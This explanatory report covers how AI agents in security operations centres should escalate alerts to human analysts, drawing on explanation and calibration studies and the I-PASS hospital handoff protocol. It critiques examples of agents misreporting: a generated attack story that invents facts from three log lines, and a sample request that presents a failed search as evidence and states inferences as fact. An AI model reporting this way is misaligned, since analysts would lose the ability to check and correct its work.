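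The paper doesn't report how often the AI was right, so its results don't show that hybrids make people better judges. If the AI was usually right, people could have scored 82% just by following it more often. The experiment also had no condition in which people saw the recommendation without an explanation, so we can't tell whether even the confidence bar helped or harmed. Rajhans calls the trust score "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire about how much people trust the system, so a higher score doesn't mean that the trust was better placed.

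Rajhans reports that beginners tended to accept the rationales uncritically, but gives no separate figures for them. People also spent about 20 seconds on each alert, which is too little time to open a log and check a claim.

Counterfactuals are promising because they can suggest what to check next, as Ndichu and colleagues also point out. For the finance director's account, an agent could write, "This login would look normal if the director were travelling." The analyst would then know to check whether the director was away. But counterfactuals also add work. In *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification*, Singh and Mulgund conclude from a study of security professionals that explanations shift mental effort without removing it, partly because people's attention moves from the original signal to the explanation.

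### What analysts say they want

For *Too Much to Trust?* (2025), Rastogi, Pant and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC practitioners and interviewed 24 about explanations. Interviewees wanted to see the suspicious domain or address and the next steps first. They also wanted local context, such as whether the user had ever opened the file at that hour. They had little use for charts of how much each feature contributed to the verdict.

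Participants said they would accept less accurate outputs if the explanation seemed relevant and cited evidence. One participant thought extra information that was only 60% accurate would still save time 60% of the time. This preference is worrying in a SOC because it doesn't account for the harm the other 40% might do. The survey didn't test whether participants would act on such outputs.

Rastogi and colleagues coded statements from the interviews for trust and level of detail, then drew a curve on which trust rises with a moderate amount of detail and falls when there is too much. The curve therefore summarises opinions, and people may not catch the most mistakes at the level of detail they trust most.

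CORTEX is a proposed design that gives Tier 1 analysts a short summary and lets Tier 2 and Tier 3 analysts open timelines and technical details. In a small pilot, analysts handled ten alerts with a basic display and with CORTEX. With CORTEX, the average time per alert fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes, and workload fell by 18%. The CORTEX paper doesn't report the number of participants or their accuracy. Analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time with CORTEX, compared with 64% without it. But an analyst who completely trusts a model that is confident and wrong also counts as a success on this measure.

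One of the paper's examples shows how a plausible story can hide mistakes. It turns three log lines into a short account of an attack in which someone broke in by trying many passwords, gained administrator rights, and may have sent data out. The lines actually show one failed login, a successful switch to the administrator account about a minute later, and one outgoing connection. A single failed login isn't evidence of repeated guessing, and none of the lines shows how the intruder got in. The account also attributes the attack to the Windows command shell, although the commands come from a Unix-like system such as Linux. The activity is still suspicious and should be escalated, but an analyst who accepted the account might spend the first hour looking for the wrong thing.

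### What it means for a score to be calibrated

An agent's confidence scores are calibrated if its judgments are correct as often as the scores imply. Of 100 alerts that it marks as 90% likely to be benign, about ten should be malicious. If 30 are, the agent is overconfident, and if only one is, it is underconfident. A single batch of 100 is a weak test, because a calibrated agent could, by chance, have as few as four malicious alerts or as many as 16.

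A SOC can use records of past cases to correct a badly calibrated score. If alerts that an agent scored as 95% likely to be malicious were malicious only 40% of the time, the software can show 40% instead. The SOC needs to know the true outcome for alerts the agent closed as well as for those it escalated, so the blind reviews described earlier are useful here too. Each type of alert again needs its own sample.

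A useful confidence score has to be calibrated, and it also has to differ between attacks and benign activity. In a SOC where ten of 10,000 alerts are attacks, an agent could mark every alert as 99.9% likely to be benign. Its scores would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help analysts choose which alerts to open.

Analysts also cannot use a calibrated score to identify which verdict is wrong. The 95% figure that Bono gave participants for "not malicious" verdicts was accurate, but it gave them no reason to suspect the planted miss in particular.

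A count of past cases may be easier to interpret than a percentage. A SOC manager told Rastogi and colleagues that a figure such as 92% would mean more with some context about how the system produced it. An agent could write, "Of 250 similar emails this year, 230 were phishing." The reader knows what the figure is based on and can object that this email isn't like the others. Singh and colleagues suggest frequency-based displays for later versions of ContextBuddy but haven't tested them.

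### When "90% benign" is a reason to escalate

Even a well-calibrated score can lead an analyst to the wrong decision. "90% likely to be benign" sounds like a reason to close the alert. But suppose that a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, as in Chowdhury and Tanvir's tests, and that 100 alerts have this score:

- If analysts close them all, they miss ten attacks, at a cost of 10 × 10 = 100.
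- If analysts escalate them all, they raise 90 false alarms, at a cost of 90 × 1 = 90.

Escalating is slightly better, because a 10% chance of an attack is just above the cost rule's 9% threshold. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, which is more realistic for a serious breach, closing the alerts is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, while escalating them still produces 90.

Chowdhury and Tanvir used recorded network traffic and two ordinary machine-learning classifiers, a logistic regression and a random forest, to simulate three displays. The first shows only a label, the second shows the classifier's raw confidence, and the third shows a calibrated probability with a recommendation based on costs.

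| Display | Simulated analyst escalates at | Logistic regression: missed attacks | Logistic regression: false alarms | Random forest: missed attacks | Random forest: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Raw confidence | 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Calibrated, with costs | about 9% | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

A program made all of these decisions, with no people involved, by applying a threshold that Chowdhury and Tanvir chose for each display. They assumed that analysts who see a raw score wait until it reaches 70%. That is plausible, but the assumption produced the extra misses in the second row, so they aren't evidence that real analysts behave this way. With the random forest, the raw score added only 109 misses, and the total cost was slightly lower than with the label alone.

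The third display both corrects the scores and lowers the threshold. With well-calibrated scores, a 50% threshold gives the fewest total errors. Yet with the random forest, the 50% threshold on raw scores produced about 39,400 errors, while the third display produced about 18,100. The raw scores must therefore have greatly understated the chance of an attack. A simulation that calibrated the scores and kept the threshold at 50% would show how much of the improvement came from calibration.

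Chowdhury and Tanvir have planned a study in which 25 students and 15 practitioners would judge the same alerts with all three displays. It would test whether people follow a recommendation to escalate an alert that is probably benign. Until someone runs such a study, it is safer to use a calibrated score inside the software. A SOC can set the threshold once and have the agent compare each alert's score with it, so that an analyst at the end of a shift doesn't have to remember that 90% is too low.

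### Better decisions or only more trust

Two studies outside security show that people can like an explanation without deciding any better. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people valued the explanations and looked at them more, but the explanations had no significant effect on how often people accepted the AI's advice or how confident they were in their decisions. Three participants missed the explanations. The study also cites earlier work on "placebic" explanations, in which giving a reason raises trust regardless of what the reason is.

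The other study, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), tested explanations in predictive policing. In one of its two experiments, hybrid explanations, the style that scored best in Rajhans's study, raised people's trust. No type of explanation in either experiment improved appropriate trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is. The hybrids in the two studies may have differed in design, and forecasting crime is a different task from judging an alert. Still, Rajhans's trust scores alone are a poor reason to choose a hybrid.

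The evidence for better decisions is strongest for displays that reduce the analyst's work. CSA's participants were much faster with a prepared investigation and probably more accurate, at least when the investigation was right. ContextBuddy's short selection helped beginners without raising their trust. People gave more correct answers with counterfactuals and hybrids than with a confidence bar, but this may be because they followed the AI more. There is no good evidence that long technical explanations, or confidence scores on their own, are beneficial. Rastogi and colleagues' participants trusted well-explained but less accurate outputs, and such trust could even do harm.

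A better experiment wouldn't need many more people. Bono found a 46% miss rate when analysts saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict. To test whether a new display halves that rate, researchers would need about 66 analysts per display, each shown one planted miss, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing two displays would therefore take about 132 people, fewer than the 148 in CSA's trial.

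## The hospital handoff protocol I-PASS, and a request for help built on it

Each of these experiments tested one part of a message to an analyst. Medical researchers have tested whole handoffs, because a doctor going off shift has to pass on every patient to a colleague who may never have met them. The protocol with the best evidence is I-PASS, whose name comes from the initials of its five parts. The examples are for an invented patient, a six-year-old with asthma:

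- *Illness severity*: how ill the patient is. "She is improving but could get worse tonight."
- *Patient summary*: what has happened and what the plan is. "She came in this morning with a severe attack and now needs her inhaler every three hours."
- *Action list*: what the next doctor has to do. "Listen to her chest at 22:00."
- *Situation awareness and contingency plans*: what might go wrong, and what to do then. "If she needs the inhaler more than every two hours, call the senior doctor."
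- *Synthesis by the receiver*: the incoming doctor repeats the main points and asks questions.

Shahian writes in a medical journal editorial, *I-PASS handover system*, that doctors often covered the first three parts before I-PASS existed. Contingency plans and the synthesis were unusual in hospitals, although pilots and nuclear operators routinely read critical messages back.

### Nine hospitals, before and after

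The best-known study of I-PASS is *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), by Amy Starmer and colleagues. They recorded errors across 10,740 admissions to children's wards in nine hospitals, for six months before and six months after the hospitals adopted I-PASS.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
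| Non-preventable harm per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Minutes of spoken handoff per patient | 2.4 | 2.5 |

After I-PASS started, errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, while handoffs took barely any longer. The study had no comparison hospitals, so another change in the same months could explain part of the drop. Non-preventable harm stayed about the same, which makes it less likely that the later patients were healthier. The nurses who looked for errors knew whether I-PASS had started, but the doctors who classified each case did not.

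The effect also varied by hospital and type of error. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. One hospital, where the rate dropped from 54.0 to 29.8, had a large influence on the total, and without it the overall reduction would be about 17%. Medication errors, nearly half of the total before I-PASS, hardly changed.

Besides adopting the list of five headings, the hospitals gave doctors a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-play, had senior colleagues watch their handoffs and give feedback, and put up posters to remind everyone of the protocol. Nobody can tell from this study which of these measures reduced the errors.

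### Later studies and their critics

I-PASS also seemed to work beyond children's wards. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, followed 32 hospitals, half of which used I-PASS on adult wards. The share of spoken handoffs that usually or always contained all five parts rose from 20% to 66%. Observers rated 31% of the receivers' syntheses as very good or excellent before the programme and 83% after. Doctors reported 47% less harm from bad handoffs.

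That last figure is weaker evidence than the 2014 results because it comes from the doctors' own survey answers. They knew the programme had started, and only 58.6% responded. Several of the researchers also hold shares in a company that trains hospitals in I-PASS, though they designed the study before the company existed and had separate statisticians analyse the data.

Other groups have found better handoffs without healthier patients. In a randomised trial that Shahian discusses, doctors in six Argentine intensive care units for children followed the protocol, but preventable harm stayed at 60.4 events per 1,000 days in hospital. The true effect could have been anything from a 26% reduction to a 34% increase, which narrowly excludes the 30% reduction found in 2014. *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness* (Parent, LaGrone and colleagues, 2018) tested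 a version in eight intensive care units. By Shahian's account, staff felt badly prepared after 7.2% of handoffs, down from 10.2%, but patients did not recover any faster. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that surgeons still followed the format after 18 months, again with no significant change in complications or readmissions.

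Shahian acknowledges that only the developers' own studies had shown fewer errors or less harm, yet calls the evidence "overwhelming". He argues that a handoff is one of many influences on a patient, so a trial can easily miss its effect. That is fair, but one could use the same argument to dismiss almost any negative result.

McCarthy, Motala and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions*. They reviewed ten studies of I-PASS and its variants and found moderate-certainty evidence that the protocol reduces errors and harm. Most of the studies only compared periods before and after its introduction, and most combined it with training and other measures. Another review, *Physician inpatient handoffs* (2025), calls the evidence on efforts to improve handoffs mixed.

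McCarthy and colleagues describe a German trial in which doctors in seven intensive care wards got a handoff checklist on a tablet, with brief instructions. The checklist included a read-back, but deaths, length of stay and readmissions did not change significantly compared with periods when the tablet showed an unrelated checklist. The trial was small, but a SOC shouldn't expect a template alone to achieve what months of training and feedback achieved in the American hospitals.

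### What carries over to a SOC

McCarthy and colleagues quote a definition of a handoff as a transfer of information "along with authority and responsibility". An escalation fits that definition because the analyst takes over the decision. When the agent asks a question or requests approval, it keeps the alert, which is more like a nurse phoning a doctor about a patient who is getting worse. Hospitals often use a shorter protocol for such calls, SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), though the evidence for it is weaker than for I-PASS.

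The order of I-PASS suits an escalation because the analyst first learns how urgent the matter is, then what happened, what to do and what could go wrong. An escalation also needs a deadline and a reason for it, because at Capita the alert's "high" label did not distinguish it from the others in the queue.

Doctors have more time for each handoff than analysts do. In the nine hospitals, they discussed about 11 patients per session in less than half an hour. The SOC in the earlier example receives 127 escalations a day. At the doctors' pace of about two and a half minutes each, an analyst would spend more than five hours just reading them. The first screen therefore has to be much shorter than a doctor's handoff, with further detail for the analyst to open when needed.

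Doctors usually talk through a handoff at a fixed hour, but an agent may send its request when no analyst is free. The contingency plan therefore has to cover both a lack of reply and changes in the attack.

The most important difference from a hospital handoff is that an agent can invent facts. A departing doctor can also be wrong, but has usually examined the patient, and the colleague taking over can go and check. Synthesis would not catch an invented fact, because the receiver can repeat it perfectly. If the analyst at the university had read back the made-up tunnel address, both sides would have agreed on a false detail.

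Hospitals struggle to get staff to keep filling in every part of I-PASS. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls this the protocol's most evident limitation and cites a study in which a structured electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96%. Completeness is easier to enforce with an agent, because software can block any request with an empty field. But a language model may invent a plausible entry when it has no information, so the form has to accept "not known".

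### A complete request

The following alert is invented. At 13:58, a new rule appears in the mailbox of Maria Keane, a payroll clerk, and starts forwarding emails to an address outside the company. The agent investigates, takes two temporary steps and tries to find out whether Keane made the rule. By 14:15 it has no answer, so it escalates the alert. The analyst sees this first:

| Field | First screen |
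|---|---|
| Decision needed | Is an intruder using payroll clerk Maria Keane's mailbox, and should you disable her account? |
| Deadline | 14:45, because she submits the pay file at 15:30 |
| If nobody answers | The agent phones the on-call manager at 14:30. At 14:45 it disables the account and asks Keane's deputy, Tom Ellis, to submit the file. |
| Main fact | At 13:58, someone logged in as Keane created a rule that forwards payslip emails outside the company (record MA-2093). |
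| What would settle it | Did Keane create the rule? Phone her on the number in the staff directory. |
| Already done | The agent switched off the rule and ended her open sessions. |

This is just over 100 words, or about half a minute's reading. An analyst who reaches Keane at once may need nothing else. A click opens the remaining fields, which start with the observed facts. Each record number links to the original in the SIEM or the mail system.

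| Time | Observed fact | Original record |
|---|---|---|
| 13:52 | Someone logged in to Keane's account with the correct password and second factor, from an internet address that the account had not used in the past 90 days. | Login log, SI-4471 |
| 13:58 | A session from the same address created the rule. It forwards emails that contain "payslip" or "bank details" and moves the originals out of the inbox. | Mailbox log, MA-2093 |
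| 13:58 | The rule's name is "Provider changeover". Whoever created the rule chose this text. | Mailbox log, MA-2093 |
| 13:59–14:05 | The rule forwarded three emails. | Message log, MT-0817 |
| Planned | The company will move its payroll to an outside provider on 2 November. | Change register, CR-118 |

The agent's inferences are in a separate list, with the records behind them:

- The person who logged in at 13:52 probably created the rule (SI-4471, MA-2093).
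- That person may have wanted to hide the emails from Keane, because the rule moves them out of her inbox (MA-2093).

A statement is a fact if the analyst can confirm it just by opening the record, and an inference if the analyst also has to agree with some reasoning. Ordinary software should copy the times, addresses and names in the first table straight from the logs, so that the language model writes only the inferences and explanations. The model still chooses which facts to include, so it can mislead by leaving something out.

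To make that less likely, the request then gives the best case for each side.

| | Benign explanation | Malicious explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Keane was preparing for the move to the new provider and working over her phone's internet connection. | An intruder took over the account to collect bank details or redirect salaries. |
| Evidence for it | The move is in the change register. | The address is new, the rule hides the emails, and the pay file is due today. |
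| Evidence against it | Keane had exchanged no emails with the outside address before. | The login passed the second-factor check, though an intruder may have tricked Keane into approving it. |

The rule's name does not count as evidence for the benign explanation, because an intruder could have chosen it to look harmless.

The next part lists what the agent could not find out. It distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed.

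| Search | Result |
|---|---|
| Earlier emails to or from the outside address, past 90 days | Found nothing. The log covers the whole period. |
| Whether the 13:52 login came from a company laptop | Failed. The device register returned an error at 14:03, so the answer is not known. |
| Phone call to Keane, and a question to payroll manager Ruth Shah | No answer by 14:15. |

The last two fields cover the actions and the business:

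- *Actions taken and how to undo them:* At 14:05, the agent switched off the rule and saved a copy. The analyst can switch it back on from the mailbox settings. The agent also ended all open sessions and required a new login, which needs no undoing because Keane can simply log in again. Nobody can recall the three forwarded emails.
- *Owner and business impact:* Ruth Shah is responsible for the payroll mailboxes. Keane's pay file covers 1,900 employees, and if nobody submits it by 15:30, they get their salaries a day late. Ellis has the access to submit it. Whoever does so should first check any bank details that changed after 13:52.

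The request contains no verdict or confidence score. The agent escalated because it could not decide, and a wrong verdict could mislead the analyst.

The settling fact also doesn't show whether the outside address belongs to the new provider. If Keane says she created the rule, the analyst has no reason to disable her account, but somebody still has to check the address, because a fraudster could have phoned her and asked for the emails.

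### A poor request for the same alert

An agent with the same search results could have sent this:

> HIGH PRIORITY: Suspicious inbox rule on m.keane. An attacker has compromised this account and is stealing payroll data. The login came from an unmanaged device. There is no legitimate reason for this rule. Confidence: 95%. Recommended action: disable account. Please review as soon as possible.

The worse request is shorter than the first screen of the better one and sounds more certain. If an intruder is in the mailbox, it may lead to the right action sooner. But if the agent is wrong, an analyst would have to repeat the investigation to notice the mistake.

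| Poor request | The problem | Better request |
|---|---|---|
| "High priority" and "as soon as possible" | Many alerts in the queue have the same label. | Gives 14:45 as the deadline and explains why |
| "An attacker has compromised this account" | This is an inference, but it reads like a fact. | Lists what the logs show and two explanations for it |
| "The login came from an unmanaged device" | The device search failed, so nobody knows this. | Reports the error and says "not known" |
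| "There is no legitimate reason for this rule" | The agent ignored the planned change of provider. | Cites the change register as evidence for a benign explanation |
| "Confidence: 95%" | The analyst can't tell where the number comes from. | Names the one fact that would settle the matter |
| "Disable account" | The analyst may not know that the clerk has a pay file to submit. | Names the deputy and the cost of missing 15:30 |
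| No record numbers | The analyst has to find the logs again. | Links each fact to its record |
| No list of actions | The analyst may think the rule is still forwarding emails, and won't know that three have already gone. | States what the agent did, how to undo it and what nobody can undo |
| No plan for silence | The alert may wait in the queue, like Capita's. | Says whom the agent will call and what it will do at 14:45 |

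In the sentence about the device, the agent presents a failed search as evidence of an attack. This is the hardest mistake to notice because the sentence is specific and fits the rest of the story.

### Shorter forms for a question and an approval request

The agent doesn't need the full form if it lacks only a fact or a permission. At 14:06, before it escalated, it sent Ruth Shah the question in the table below. If Keane had then answered "no", the agent would have had a clear case and could have sent the analyst the approval request.

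| Field | Question to the payroll manager | Approval request to the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent needs | "Please ask Maria Keane in person or by phone: did she create an email rule at 13:58 today?" | "Disable Maria Keane's account now?" |
| Reason | The rule sends payslip emails outside the company. | Keane says she did not create the rule that forwards payslip emails (call record, MA-2093). |
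| Deadline | 14:15 | 14:45 |
| What follows | If yes, the agent checks the outside address with Shah. If no, it asks the analyst for permission to disable the account. | If approved, Keane loses access and Ellis submits the pay file. An analyst can restore the account in about a minute. |
| Alternative | None | Reset her password and second factor, and leave the account open |
| If nobody answers | The agent escalates the alert. | The agent phones the on-call manager at 14:30 and disables the account at 14:45. |

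The question leaves out the login history and the competing explanations because Shah doesn't need them to ask Keane one thing. It includes an instruction not to ask by email, since an intruder could answer from Keane's mailbox.

The approval request covers one account and one action, so a "yes" doesn't allow the agent to disable other payroll accounts where it finds the same rule.

### How the reply confirms understanding

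Suppose the analyst opens the escalation at 14:20 and reaches Keane two minutes later. She has been in a meeting since half past one and knows nothing about a rule. An "acknowledged" button would show only that somebody clicked it, so the reply form has four fields:

- *What happened, in your own words:* "Someone else got into Keane's mailbox and set up the forwarding rule."
- *What decided it:* "Phone call with Keane at 14:22, and record MA-2093."
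- *Decision:* "Disable the account now. Ellis submits the pay file after checking today's changes to bank details."
- *Who does what next:* "I'm taking over the alert and contacting the people whose emails went out. The agent searches all other mailboxes for the same outside address and reports by 14:50."

The first field is equivalent to the doctor's synthesis. The agent must not fill it in beforehand, because the university analysts often kept the agent's draft almost word for word, and copied text doesn't show that the analyst understood the handoff.

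The agent compares the reply with its records before it acts. If the analyst had written that no emails left the company, the agent would point to the three in the message log. If the reply named a different account, ordinary software should block the action until the analyst corrects it. When the reply and the records agree, the agent disables the account, contacts Ellis and starts its search. It then reports the result of each step, including any that failed. If Ellis doesn't answer, for example, the analyst has to know well before 15:30.

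Responsibility should pass to the analyst only when the agent has accepted the reply. Until then, the agent keeps the deadline in place and calls the on-call manager as planned. Otherwise, an analyst could open the request, get distracted by another alert and leave the request without an owner.

Writing the first field takes perhaps half a minute, or about an hour a day for 127 escalations. That is a lot of time, but the sentence can also serve as the reason for closing the case.

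When the agent asks a question, it becomes the receiver of the information, so it has to confirm what it understood. Suppose Shah had answered, "Yes, that's fine, it's for the new provider." The agent should reply, "Keane may forward payslip emails to this one address until 2 November. This does not apply to other mailboxes or addresses. Is that correct?" Shah can then correct a permission that is too broad before the agent stores it.

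### Which fields rest on evidence

Nobody has tested this form as a whole. Some of its parts have support from SOCs or hospitals, and others are design judgements.

| Part of the request | Basis | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Links to original records | Evidence from a SOC | University analysts used their agent much more after it began attaching screenshots, though other things changed too. |
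| Short first screen | Limited evidence | ContextBuddy's short selection of evidence helped 13 people, nearly all beginners. |
| No verdict or confidence score | Indirect evidence | Wrong "not malicious" verdicts misled analysts in Bono's trial, but he did not test escalations without a verdict. |
| Contingency plan and confirmation by the receiver | Evidence from hospitals | Both belong to I-PASS, but the studies tested the whole programme. |
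| Failed and empty searches | Evidence about agents | Agents in the benchmark closed far more attack alerts after empty searches. Nobody has tested whether the list helps analysts. |
| Owner and business impact | Practitioners' opinions | Many interviewees complained about missing local context. |
| Deadline and action if nobody answers | Design judgement | Capita's alert waited for 58 hours, but no study compares different defaults. |
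| Facts apart from inferences | Design judgement | Google's analysts found factual errors in many AI summaries. Nobody has tested whether separate lists make them easier to spot. |
| Benign and malicious explanations | Design judgement | AIDA's Adversary helped remove false alarms, but it addressed another model, not a person. |
| Actions taken and how to undo them | Design judgement | In two university cases, the agent recommended something that somebody had already done. |
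| The one fact that would settle the matter | Design judgement | A single local fact explained most of the university's tunnel alerts. |

A SOC could try the form on one type of alert and record which fields analysts open before they decide. If analysts rarely open the two explanations, the SOC could shorten or remove them. It should keep the instructions for undoing an action even if nobody reads them for months, because an analyst who needs them will probably be in a hurry.
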